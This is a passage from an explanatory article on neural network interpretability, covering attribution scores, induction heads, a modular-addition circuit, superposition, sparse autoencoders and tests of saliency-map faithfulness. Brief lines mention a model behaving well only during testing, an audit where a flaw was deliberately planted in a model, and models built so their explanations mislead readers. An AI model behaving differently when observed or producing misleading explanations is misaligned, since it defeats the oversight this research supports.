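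| Network | Output at (1, 1) | Shapley values | Integrated gradients | Output at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1,\,x_1+x_2)$ | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| $\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)$ | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |

An applicant who loses the guarantor still gets the loan from the $\min$ network, but not from the $\max$ network, which requires both. The scores are the same for both networks because both methods take averages. For Shapley values, adding the first input raises the output by 1 in the $\min$ network, and adding the second raises it by 1 in the $\max$ network, so each input averages 0.5 in both. Integrated gradients finds a slope of 1 on the first half of the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) for the $\min$ network and on the second half for the $\max$ network, which also averages to 0.5.

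The inputs of the product $x_1x_2$ also get 0.5 each, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* shows, even though neither has any effect without the other. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives an example with three independent inputs, $x_1+2x_2x_3$, each averaging 0. At (1, 1, 1) every input gets a Shapley value of 1, but resetting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the output by 1, while resetting either $x_2$ or $x_3$ to 0 lowers it by 2.

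These scores all correctly divide up the change in the output. Adding interaction scores would distinguish the $\max$ network (+0.5 for each input) from the $\min$ network (−0.5) and the average (0). That is enough for two inputs, but a 224-by-224-pixel photograph has more than a billion pairs of pixels, and the interactions that matter for recognising a dog involve many pixels at once.

We can also look at what the networks compute. The $\min$ network is $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$ and the $\max$ network is $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$. These formulas let anyone work out the output for every applicant. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding similarly, as knowing enough about a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it.

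Large networks don't come with a short formula, and one may not exist. Sharkey and colleagues say that mechanistic work relies on a basic hypothesis of deep learning, that networks generalise because they reuse the same computation for many inputs. If that is right, finding one shared computation explains a whole class of predictions. If a network has only memorised its examples, there may be no general rule to find.

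### From single units to circuits

Researchers began with the question of what a single unit responds to. In 2009 Dumitru Erhan and colleagues proposed activation maximisation. They kept a trained network's weights fixed and searched for the input that made one chosen unit as active as possible:

$$x^*=\arg\max_{\lVert x\rVert=\rho} h(x).$$

Here $h(x)$ is the unit's activation, and fixing the input's size at $\rho$ stops the search from simply making the input larger. Simonyan and colleagues produced their class images similarly, by maximising a class score.

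Feature visualisation, which Olah and colleagues presented in 2017, extended this to units throughout a large image network. It starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until a unit responds strongly, with restrictions that keep the picture from turning into meaningless speckle. The result might look like a floppy ear or a car wheel, but a person still has to decide what it shows.

Network dissection, which David Bau and colleagues developed around the same time, replaces that judgement with a measurement. It uses a large set of photographs in which people have labelled the pixels that belong to each concept, such as "lamp" or "grass". For each unit, the researchers mark the areas where it is most active and compare them with the labelled areas:

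$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{pixels in both areas}}{\text{pixels in either area}} .$$

If a unit is active on 50 pixels, the lamp covers 40, and 30 are in both areas, the two areas cover 60 pixels together and the score is 30/60, or 0.5. A unit that scores well for lamps over the whole collection counts as a lamp detector. The method can only find concepts that people have labelled.

Both methods describe a unit's behaviour over many images, so their explanations are global, but they don't show how the network computes the unit's activation. *Zoom In*, which Olah and colleagues published in 2020, examined the weights to explain this, as Hinton had done for the family network. It studied InceptionV1, an early version of Google's Inception image classifier, and described the network in terms of features, the weights that connect them, and circuits, which are groups of connected features that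 carry out a task. A feature is a property that the network represents internally, such as a curve at a particular angle.

*Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023) gives several examples from this network. Each position in a convolutional network's small grids of weights corresponds to a position in the image. The car detector's weights from a window detector are positive at the top of the grid, and its weights from a wheel detector are positive at the bottom. A unit for a dog's head and neck has positive weights from a dog-head detector only on the side where the head should be. Later curve detectors have positive weights from earlier ones with the same orientation and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. The pattern of weights rotates with the later detector's orientation.

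A weight means little until a person knows what the units at both ends represent, so a mistake about one unit can spread to the explanation of the next. Olah therefore treats feature visualisations like variable names, as helpful labels but not decisive evidence. For the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues checked their explanation much more thoroughly, and even wrote the weights of the whole circuit by hand from their understanding of it.

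### How the field got its name

The term "mechanistic interpretability" came from the same project. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces its first public use to the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published in the online journal *Distill* from March 2020, beginning with *Zoom In*. Olah coined the term to distinguish work on circuits from saliency maps, which many of his colleagues at Google Brain distrusted. Shortly before Olah left Google, a senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". He wanted a name that would get such skeptics to take a second look.

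Olah and others from the project then moved to Anthropic, an AI company he co-founded, and turned from images to language. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave what Saphra and Wiegreffe consider the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability. It compared the work to reverse engineering a compiled program, in which a programmer recovers readable source code from machine code. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* extends the comparison, treating the weights as the compiled program and the architecture as the machine that runs it.

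Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that this approach was new in computer vision, where interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, but object that in language processing it continued existing work. Language processing researchers had been analysing the internals of networks since at least 2016 and had held their own workshop since 2018. They had linked individual neurons to sentiment and syntax, and had often tested these links by intervening on the network. Activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run, is now a standard mechanistic tool. The newcomers traced it to a 2022 paper, but two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020.

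The two communities also published in different places. Until mid-2023, most of the newer work appeared on blogs and forums, so many language researchers didn't know about it. They later complained that it had rediscovered their methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that "mechanistic" now often indicates who did the research more than how they did it.

The history supports Saphra and Wiegreffe's complaint about credit, but it doesn't weaken the case for the approach. Two groups independently came to study the same internal parts, and Saphra and Wiegreffe say that the work on induction heads went beyond earlier studies of attention by explaining how pairs of heads work together. They also propose a strict definition that doesn't depend on the researchers' community. Research is mechanistic, by this definition, if it finds causal mechanisms inside a network that explain how the network gets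 from input to output.

### How induction heads continue a pattern

Induction heads are parts of a language model that help it continue patterns from earlier in a text. If token A (a word or piece of a word) was followed by token B earlier, they make B more likely the next time A appears.

The models are transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in the text, and each layer adds its results to those lists. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. Attention heads are the components that move information from one token's list to another's. At position $i$, a head gives every position $j$ up to that point a weight $A_{ij}$ and adds the following to the list at $i$:

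$$W_O\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_V x_j ,\qquad A_{ij}\ \text{is large when}\ (W_Qx_i)\cdot(W_Kx_j)\ \text{is large.}$$

Here $x_j$ is the list at position $j$, and the four matrices $W$ are learned in training. $W_Qx_i$ is the query and $W_Kx_j$ is the key. Queries and keys determine where the head copies information from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies.

Take a text in which "Mrs Dursley" appears early on and "Mrs" has just appeared again, and treat each word as one token. Two heads in different layers then produce the prediction "Dursley":

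1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head adds information about the preceding token to every position. The list at "Dursley" now also records that "Mrs" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token, "Mrs", and its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. The best match is the position whose preceding token was "Mrs", which is "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies the token at that position, which raises the score of "Dursley" as the next word.

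The steps don't depend on what A and B are. They also explain why one attention layer isn't enough. Without the previous-token head, the list at "Dursley" contains nothing about the previous word, so no key there can match "Mrs".

Elhage and colleagues found this circuit in a two-layer transformer with only attention heads. They tested it on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together is useless. The induction heads still attended most to the token that had followed the current one before. Multiplying out the relevant weight matrices also showed that the heads match identical tokens and raise the scores of the tokens they copy. Elhage and colleagues had first picked out these heads because they used the previous-token head's output a lot, but they argued that this didn't make the check circular, since heavy use of that output didn't imply that the heads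 would match identical tokens.

### What induction heads do in larger models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, asked whether induction heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token.

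"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training. It measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 during a short period early in training. A loss that is lower by 0.4 typically makes the probability of the correct token about 1.5 times as high. Induction heads, which look for earlier occurrences of the current token and predict the token that followed, formed in the same period. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning. After the change, models also made the mistakes one would expect from induction heads. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, a model became worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had already been followed by "Dursley"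 twice.

Induction heads and in-context learning develop together, but this doesn't show that one causes the other, so Olsson and colleagues intervened. They changed the architecture so that a key could combine information from a token and the one before it, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. They also switched off individual heads in small trained models and found that, in those with only attention heads, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads.

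The evidence was weaker for large models, where Olsson and colleagues had no such tests and described their case as mainly correlational. But in a 40-layer model, they found heads that passed the random-token test and also matched more abstract patterns. One matched words in a sentence with their translations in another language. Another gave about 65% of its attention weight to earlier examples of the same pattern, such as a month followed by an animal.

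*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that switched off all the induction heads in three models processing artificial token sequences. Performance fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. It also dropped sharply in a model with 3 billion parameters but stayed above chance, so that model had some other way to make predictions. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how the heads form, using a simplified task and a modified transformer. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights, and found that only three of those dimensions matter for the appearance of an induction head. The time an induction head takes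 to form grows with the square of the text's length.

### How a network adds modulo 113

Induction heads are one component of a model, but for a small enough network, researchers can try to explain everything it does. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* for a one-layer transformer they trained to add modulo 113. This is addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which is 37 past a full turn, so the answer is 37.

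The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but nearly all the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it suddenly learned to answer the rest as well. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to add by rotation. It turns a number $a$ into an angle $w_ka$, where $w_k=2\pi k/113$, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. The whole number $k$ is the frequency. It determines how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go around the circle. The network then combines the two inputs using standard identities from trigonometry:

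$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb),$$

and a similar one for the sine. The last step gives each candidate answer $c$ a score,

$$\text{score}(c)\approx\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are constants. The sum has only five terms, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. The angle here is $2\pi k(a+b-c)/113$. Since 113 is prime and doesn't divide $k$, this is a whole number of turns only if 113 divides $a+b-c$, which means $c$ is the correct answer. For 100 + 50 and $c=37$, $a+b-c$ is 113, so all five cosines equal 1.

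One frequency would be enough in principle, but it would leave almost no margin, because some wrong answer always has a cosine of 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The closest wrong answers differ from one frequency to another, so adding the cosines separates the right answer from the rest. With five equally weighted frequencies, the right answer to 100 + 50 scores 5 and the closest wrong answers score 2.59. One of these is 53, which has cosines above 0.94 at three frequencies but 0.34 and −0.65 at the other two.

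### How Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation

Their first evidence came from the weights and activations. The part of the network that encodes the input numbers makes significant use of only six frequencies, and later layers make significant use of five of them. Of the 512 units in the network's middle layer, 433 closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. The five-term sum accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

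A pattern in the activations might not affect the network's answers, so Nanda and colleagues altered the network and measured the loss. Guessing at random among the 113 possible answers would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 units by their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
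| Keep only the ten combinations of units that carry the sines and cosines | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten combinations and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss a lot, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the parts identified in the explanation improved the predictions, and removing those parts left the network worse than guessing. These tests are much stronger than agreement with human intuition, because the explanation specifies in advance which parts matter.

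The explanation also accounted for grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did throughout training with only the five frequencies, and without them. The network memorised the training pairs during about the first 1,400 passes. The rotation method then developed gradually until about pass 9,400, while accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. That accuracy improved suddenly afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. The researchers had used weight decay, a training rule that penalises large weights, and the rotation method needs smaller weights than memorising does. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the network never generalised.

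An attribution for 100 + 50 could only divide the credit between 100 and 50, and that division could be the same for a network that has memorised the answer and one that can add. However, Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain a small network that does one task, and they say that larger models will require automated methods. They also couldn't predict when grokking would happen.

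### Why single neurons mix meanings

In most networks, many units, usually called neurons, are harder to interpret than the curve detectors or the units of the addition network. Neurons are often polysemantic, which means that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads can be polysemantic too, and that some representations may be spread across several layers. Explaining a network may therefore require dividing it into parts other than its neurons, attention heads and layers.

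The leading hypothesis is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, meaning a particular combination of neuron activations. Olah describes small test networks that fit five features into two dimensions. One way to do this is to point them at the corners of a regular pentagon:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
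| A | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Every feature affects neuron 1, so its activation alone is weak evidence of which feature is present. A later layer can tell the features apart by measuring how far the activations extend in each feature's direction. When only B is present, the reading is 1 for B, 0.31 for A and C, and −0.81 for D and E. Ignoring readings of 0.31 or less leaves only B.

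The scheme fails when certain features occur together. If A and C are both present, the activations add up to (0.19, 0.59). The readings are 0.19 for A and C but 0.62 for B, so the later layer would detect B, which is absent, and miss A and C. Superposition therefore suits features that are rarely present at the same time. The test networks Olah describes stored more features when the features were rarer.

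### How sparse autoencoders separate features

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the original one. It turns a list of activations $x$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $f$, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat x=W_d f+b_d .$$

Training minimises

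$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i .$$

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations, and the second penalises using many features at once. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. In the pentagon example, a successful autoencoder would learn five columns for two neurons. Given the activations (0.31, 0.95), it would activate only feature B.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so unlike network dissection, it can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. But it relies on the same assumption of rarity. For the activations (0.19, 0.59), reporting B at a strength of 0.62 incurs a smaller penalty than reporting A and C at a strength of 1 each, and both rebuild the activations equally well, so the autoencoder would wrongly report B. The penalty favors simple explanations, but the simplest one isn't always what the network represents.

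Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, reports that researchers at Anthropic, the company he heads, used this method to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial language model. One stood for genres of music that express discontent. There were too many features for people to label, so the researchers used an AI system to describe them. To test a feature, researchers can intervene on it. When they strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. This shows that the feature affects the output, but not that it represents only the bridge. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so the 30 million would be a small fraction.

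### Attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't explain a network's algorithm, so Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to show how features produce each other. The layers between the attention layers contain most of a transformer's neurons and are hard to read because of superposition, so the researchers first replaced them with cross-layer transcoders, as Sawant and Krejčí (2026) describe in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the activations it is given, a transcoder imitates what a layer does to them. For example, its features for "Michael Jordan" and "sport" might together activate one for a discussion of basketball.

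For one particular text, the researchers then hold the attention weights fixed at the values they took in the original model. With those fixed, each feature's effect on the input of a later feature is linear, so the contribution of a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is simply

$$a_s\times w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the total weight of all the direct paths from $s$ to $t$. This is gradient × input again, but between features inside the network instead of from pixels to a class score. The graph connects the words of the text, the features and the possible outputs by these contributions. Since there are a great many, the researchers keep only the important ones. The graph also includes error terms for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce.

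Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The Dallas feature activates a Texas feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". An attribution over the words of the question might give high scores to "Dallas" and "capital", but it couldn't show the step through Texas, because "Texas" isn't in the question. Anthropic researchers tested that step by replacing the Texas features with California features, and the model answered "Sacramento".

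Attribution is thus once again a tool in a field that took its name to set itself apart from saliency maps. Like a saliency map, each graph explains the model's answer to only one text. To explain a class of problems, researchers have to find the same features and connections in many graphs, or confirm by intervention that a mechanism works on other texts.

### Where the work stands in 2026

Mechanistic interpretability researchers have explained small networks almost completely and found many individual mechanisms in large ones, but nobody has a complete account of a large language model. Their methods have also changed quickly. Barez and colleagues date the first extraction of features from models with billions of parameters to 2024. Their survey also covers AI agents that carry out parts of the analysis and tools that describe a network's activations in ordinary language.

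Researchers now disagree about how much of a network they need to understand. Barez and colleagues distinguish an ambitious programme, which aims for a complete mechanistic account, from a pragmatic one, which judges methods by whether they help with specific safety tasks. Other researchers, including Nanda and colleagues, have studied how mechanisms form during training, and some train models to report on their own internal states.

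Amodei would bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability will work like a medical scan that can reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced models. Anthropic aims to detect most model problems by 2027. In one of its experiments, a team deliberately gave a model a flaw, and several other teams found it. Some of them made good use of interpretability tools, though they also had other methods available. But Amodei fears that AI may advance too quickly for the research to keep up.

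Barez and colleagues are more cautious, saying it isn't clear that current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that other safety methods miss, such as a model behaving well only during testing. They also report problems with sparse autoencoders. For example, training the same one twice can produce different features.

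## Do attribution scores reflect what the model computes?

Saphra and Wiegreffe list seven papers from 2016 to 2020 that raised doubts about saliency maps. Testing the maps is difficult because nobody knows the correct map for a photograph, and knowing it would require already understanding the network.

Researchers have therefore looked for properties that any faithful set of scores should have. The scores should change when the model changes, and stay the same when a change to the input makes no difference to the model. Removing the parts of the input with the highest scores should damage the model's prediction the most. The scores should also let a reader predict how the model would respond to a small change in the input.

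### Maps from networks with random weights

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image, using no model and no training data. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps. A saliency map that outlines a bird can seem a sensible explanation for the answer "bird" even if the network didn't use the outline.

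"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels until it gets more than 95% of them right, then compares its maps with those of the original network. The new network can only memorise the labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. If an explanation of CT scans stayed the same after the diagnoses were assigned at random, it couldn't have explained how scans relate to diagnoses.

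Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on an Inception network trained on ImageNet and on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. With random weights, the results were:

| Method | Effect on the map |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | Changed substantially |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changed, however many layers were random |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Looked similar, but the signs no longer matched |

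With shuffled labels, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed too. Guided backpropagation's maps changed somewhat but still highlighted most of the digit.

The last row of the table results from multiplying the gradient by the image. Suppose four pixels have brightness 0, 0, 1 and 1, with gradients of 0.4, −0.9, 0.7 and −0.5 in the trained network and −0.8, 0.3, −0.6 and 0.9 in the random one. The products are 0, 0, 0.7 and −0.5 for the trained network and 0, 0, −0.6 and 0.9 for the random one. A heatmap of absolute values highlights the same two pixels for both networks, because the dark pixels always score zero, even though the two networks give the bright pixels scores of opposite sign.

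Guided backpropagation's failure is more serious, because its maps did not visibly depend on anything the network had learned. Guided Grad-CAM, which builds on it, has the same problem. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Weili Nie and colleagues suggesting that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

### Two objections to the random-weight test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images can decide whether a method passes the check. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so even an untrained network may respond to it. A good method could then give the same map for the trained and untrained networks. The same problem may arise with ImageNet, where most photographs show one centred object.

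They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to use a part of the image that an untrained network would not be expected to favor. One dataset combined a digit with a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, each with 99% accuracy. Another dataset paired two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label always came from a fixed group of five classes. In these tasks, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the object that determined the answer, and both gave different maps for an untrained network.

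This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. It doesn't show that the method works on ordinary photographs, where its maps still looked the same with random weights. The evidence is also limited to example maps, with no score over the whole dataset. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the random-weight test may be too weak to tell methods apart, because both methods pass once the task is suitable.

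Their objection leaves a puzzle, since the plain gradient passed even on the original images. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, offer an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues had compared maps partly by structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two images look. For two maps $A$ and $B$, one factor in it is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

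where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance, which measures how far the two maps vary together, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps are random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the whole factor. A method that drew random dots every time would therefore get nearly the best possible score. Gradients in ReLU networks are quite noisy, so the plain gradient has an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

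Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes change little under the randomisation test. If the lower layers ignore a patch of water, no set of weights above them can make the network respond to it. They replaced the upper layers of a VGG-16 network with random weights and explained its outputs with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP still marked the outline of a fish and the contours of fingers as relevant and the lake as irrelevant. In networks with skip connections, randomising a single layer left the class scores clearly correlated with the originals, so the explanation should stay similar too.

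This second argument holds only while some learned layers remain. It can't justify guided backpropagation giving nearly the same map when every weight is random, although Yona and Greenfeld's objection might. Binder and colleagues accept that a good method should depend on the model's weights. The replies make the test less reliable for ranking methods, since a noisy method can pass, and a faithful one can fail if the random network still responds to the same object.

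### Changes that the model ignores

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, reversed the idea by changing the input in a way that couldn't affect the answer. They trained a network on handwritten digits whose pixels ran from 0 (black) to 1 (white), then subtracted 1 from every pixel. In a copy of the network, they adjusted the constant each first-layer unit adds to its weighted sum to cancel this shift. The two networks gave identical outputs for corresponding images.

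A unit with one input illustrates the effect on the scores. Suppose its weight is 2, its constant is 0 and the pixel is 0.8, so its output is 1.6. After the shift, the pixel is −0.2, and the constant has to be 2 to keep the output the same.

| | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 × 0.8 + 0 = 1.6 | 2 × (−0.2) + 2 = 1.6 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
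| Integrated gradients, baseline black | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The gradient and guided backpropagation passed this test in the experiment, while gradient × input and LRP failed. Integrated gradients passed with a black baseline but failed with a baseline of zero, because zero means black in the original images and white in the shifted ones. The pixel's two scores are therefore relative to different colors, and both are correct.

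A black baseline doesn't always help. Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern to every image and again made the network cancel it. The pattern had no effect on the output, but it still appeared in the integrated gradients maps with every baseline they tried. Few people would add a checkerboard to their data, but many rescale or shift it before training. Anyone comparing scores from two such models needs to know what an input value of zero represents in each.

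Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested how explanations respond to image changes too small for a person to see. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly and explained each classification with the gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. Randomly raising or lowering every pixel by 8 brightness levels left an average of less than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels in place. Changes designed to alter the saliency map had a much larger effect. In one photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the emphasis from the truck to a cloud above it, while the network still classified the image as a trailer truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to manipulate. Random changes mostly preserved a map's overall shape, so they would matter less to a user looking for the general area than to one interested in particular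 pixels.

The effect comes partly from the number of inputs. If a score depends on $w^Tx$, moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes $w^Tx$ by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. A photograph has over 100,000 inputs, so changes too small to see can add up to a large one and move the image to a region where the network's gradient is different.

Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that the method is working and the network itself is fragile, because the gradient at the altered image is still correct. This is a good defence of the gradient as a measurement, but it does not help a doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy, since an invisible change in the scan could lead her to choose a different place.

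The defence is weaker for LIME, which fits its simple model over a whole neighbourhood of the input. Two nearly identical images have nearly the same neighbourhood, so their explanations should be similar. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) added slight noise to images of digits and found that LIME's explanations changed greatly, although the predicted probability barely changed. Occlusion also did badly. The paper attributes LIME's sensitivity to its use of a few large patches.

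People can also exploit such weaknesses on purpose. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) notes that researchers have built models whose LIME and SHAP explanations mislead readers.

### Removing the important pixels and retraining

If a map shows which pixels matter, deleting the highest-scoring ones should lower the network's accuracy most. As with occlusion, however, part of the drop may come from the grey patches themselves. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour, a trained network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the drop had come from the first network's unfamiliarity with such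 images.

Their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore deletes the top-ranked pixels from both the training and test images and trains new networks on what remains. A better ranking should leave less information in the images and so lower the new networks' accuracy more. They first tested the procedure on artificial data with 16 variables, only four of which carried information about the answer. They deleted the 12 useless variables first, which is the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held until all 12 were gone.

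They then tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three sets of photographs, training five networks for each combination of ranking, dataset and amount removed. The table gives accuracy after removing the top 90% of pixels, where lower accuracy indicates a better ranking.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birds | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68% | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| Random | 63.53% | 38.12% | 68.37% |
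| Edge detector | 65.94% | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 60.30% | 80.87% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 59.76% | 75.69% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, using gradients | 11.09% | 12.40% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad, using gradients | 10.41% | 9.23% | 15.69% |

The three standard methods did worse than choosing pixels at random. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better, and its averaging often made the gradient and integrated gradients worse. But two variants did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps from the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of those maps.

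Part of the poor result arose because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels with large negative scores last, even though such pixels may affect the output strongly. When they squared the scores, removing the signs, all three standard methods did slightly better than random. "Worse than random" therefore applies to the signed scores, but the finding is still a strong warning against reading an ordinary map as a list of the most important pixels.

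Retraining also means that the network whose accuracy Hooker and colleagues measured isn't the one that produced the map. They argue that if accuracy drops, the deleted pixels were very probably informative to the original network as well. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, construct a case where this fails. Each image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and its label is the colour of the first pixel. Half the models rely on the first pixel and half on the second, and an accurate map marks the pixel its model relies on. Deleting the marked pixel therefore removes the information about the label only half the time. If every map marked the first pixel instead, the maps would contain no information about the model, but they would get a better ROAR score because deleting the marked pixel would always remove the information about the label.

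Something similar happens with real photographs. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a new network can fill in scattered gaps but not a large hole. In Song and colleagues' test on photographs of birds, deleting a random 50% of the pixels left accuracy at 71%, while deleting a single random rectangle of the same area cut it to 28%. They then blurred attribution maps, which makes the deleted areas more compact. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a version of the benchmark meant to correct other flaws.

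Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared tend to remove whole objects, while other methods remove pixels scattered across the image. Some of the two methods' large advantage may therefore come from the shape of their maps. How much is unknown, since the model could in fact be relying on the whole object. Scatter can't explain why signed gradients did worse than random pixels, because random pixels are at least as scattered.

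The tests also give conflicting results. Guided backpropagation fails the random-weight test, passes the shift test and comes last among the standard methods in ROAR on ImageNet. Yet it clearly outperformed the gradient and integrated gradients when Binder and colleagues covered parts of images with blurred patches without retraining the model. A single benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of which method is most faithful.

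### When explanation methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Twenty-two said they almost always run several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree about the most important variables, their order or their signs. One recalled that bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another, so only the first made the refusal look trustworthy.

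Krishna and colleagues defined measures based on these complaints. One is feature agreement, the fraction of the top $k$ variables that two explanations share, which is 0.6 if they share three of their top five. Rank agreement is stricter and counts a shared variable only if it has the same position in both lists.

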